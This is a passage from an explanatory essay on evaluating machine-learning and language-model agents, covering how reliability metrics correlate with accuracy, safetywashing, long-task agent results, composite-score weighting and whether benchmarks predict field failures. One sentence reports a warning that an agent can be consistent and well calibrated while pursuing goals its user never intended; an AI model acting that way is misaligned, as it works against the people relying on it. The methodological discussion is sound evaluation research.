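Researchers can also find out what the metrics measure by computing several of them for the same models and checking whether they agree. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Corso, Karamadian and colleagues did this for over 500 image classifiers that identified animals, land use or tumours. They measured accuracy on familiar data, robustness to shifts in the data, robustness to attacks, calibration and the ability to recognise unfamiliar kinds of input. The five measures were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset.

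*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang et al., 2022) found that language models' accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated, while the relation between accuracy and calibration varied from task to task.

The definitions explain part of the difference. HELM's robustness is accuracy on altered questions, whereas Corso and colleagues divide accuracy on altered data by accuracy on ordinary data. If three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on ordinary data and 48%, 60% and 72% on altered data, HELM's robustness correlates perfectly with accuracy. The ratio is 0.8 for all three, so it doesn't vary with accuracy. The study's correlations also adjust for the training techniques used, according to Corso's (2023) summary. Better techniques can improve several metrics at once, and the adjustment removes that shared improvement.

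In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general capability. Across dozens of language models, many safety scores correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues propose that safety research concentrate on goals that are empirically separable from capability.

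That proposal could exclude valid measures, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. Low correlation with accuracy doesn't show that a measure is useful either, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with accuracy. A measure adds something only if combining it with accuracy predicts an important outcome better than accuracy alone does.

Newer results on agents suggest that success on long tasks may add information that short-task accuracy misses. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% and fourth place on very long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about equal on short tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but Llama was 20 percentage points ahead on very long ones. Short-task accuracy would therefore mislead a bank that needs an agent for long tasks.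 The long-task results still measure accuracy, but under the conditions that the bank cares about.

The consistency scores of Rabanser and colleagues add information beyond accuracy, because they distinguish between agents that solve the same share of tasks. Their overall reliability score adds less, because it mostly follows accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended, so none of these metrics covers that kind of safety.

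### How weights decide a composite ranking

A composite score combines several metrics in one number, usually a weighted average. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for robustness, while system B scores 0.8 and 0.7.

| Weight on accuracy | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| 67% | 0.77 | 0.77 | Tie |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.78 | A |

Both systems stay the same from row to row. If A were better on both metrics, it would win under any weights, so a tester can first remove any system that another beats on every metric. The weights then matter only for ranking the rest. If the tester publishes the weight at which the lead changes (two-thirds in this case), buyers can see whether their own weight is above or below it.

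Scaling a measure implicitly weights it. Corso and colleagues turn calibration error into a score by dividing it by 0.5 and subtracting the result from 1, so an error of 0.1 gives a score of 0.8. Dividing by 0.25 instead would give 0.6 and double the effect of every difference in calibration error.

Corso and colleagues' composite is the plain average of the five scores, and a useless classifier can do well on it. Suppose a test has two equally common classes, and a classifier always gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.5. Its accuracy is 0.5, which matches its confidence, so it scores 1 for calibration. Its accuracy doesn't fall under shifts or attacks, so it scores 1 for each of those too. It can't tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, so it scores 0.5 for that. The average is 0.80. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.95 that scores 0.9 for shifts, 0.3 for attacks, 0.8 for calibration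 and 0.7 for unfamiliar inputs averages only 0.73. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the composite loses detail and isn't comprehensive. Requiring a minimum accuracy before a classifier is scored would fix this particular failure.

Averaging several benchmarks for the same ability is easier to defend. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

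Gringras found a reliability of 0.251 for a composite of four safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With only six models and four benchmarks, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the composite is useless or very good. The value may be low because the benchmarks cover different things, including social bias, truthfulness and needless refusals. If a model does well on one and badly on another, its average score doesn't describe its performance on either.

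### Do the scores predict failures in use?

In a 2025 review of several hundred language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found common weaknesses in how benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. These weaknesses make it less likely that scores are linked to performance in real use, but a review of benchmark design can't establish whether that link exists.

Hardy and colleagues come closer with a test of prediction. They estimated each model's ability from the nine pooled benchmarks, removing the effects of scaffolds and individual benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with results on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.789, against 0.463 for a simple average of scores. This means the adjusted estimates put about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside benchmarks did, and the simple average about 73%.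 Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the margins of error are wide. The test also covered only benchmark scores, and Hardy and colleagues don't claim that their estimates predict results in deployment.

Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that their reliability findings were "directionally consistent" with a growing number of field reports of agents doing worse in use than on benchmarks. This supports the view that benchmark accuracy overstates performance in use. It doesn't show whether agents with better reliability scores failed less, which a buyer needs to know.

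A direct study would follow, say, 20 agents that banks already use for similar work. The researchers would take each agent's accuracy and reliability scores from before deployment, then count failures per million tasks, using the same monitoring at every bank. If reliability scores predicted failures better than accuracy alone did, the reliability scores would pass the field check. If they didn't, the sceptic would still be wrong to say the scores measure nothing, but banks would have little reason to pay for them.
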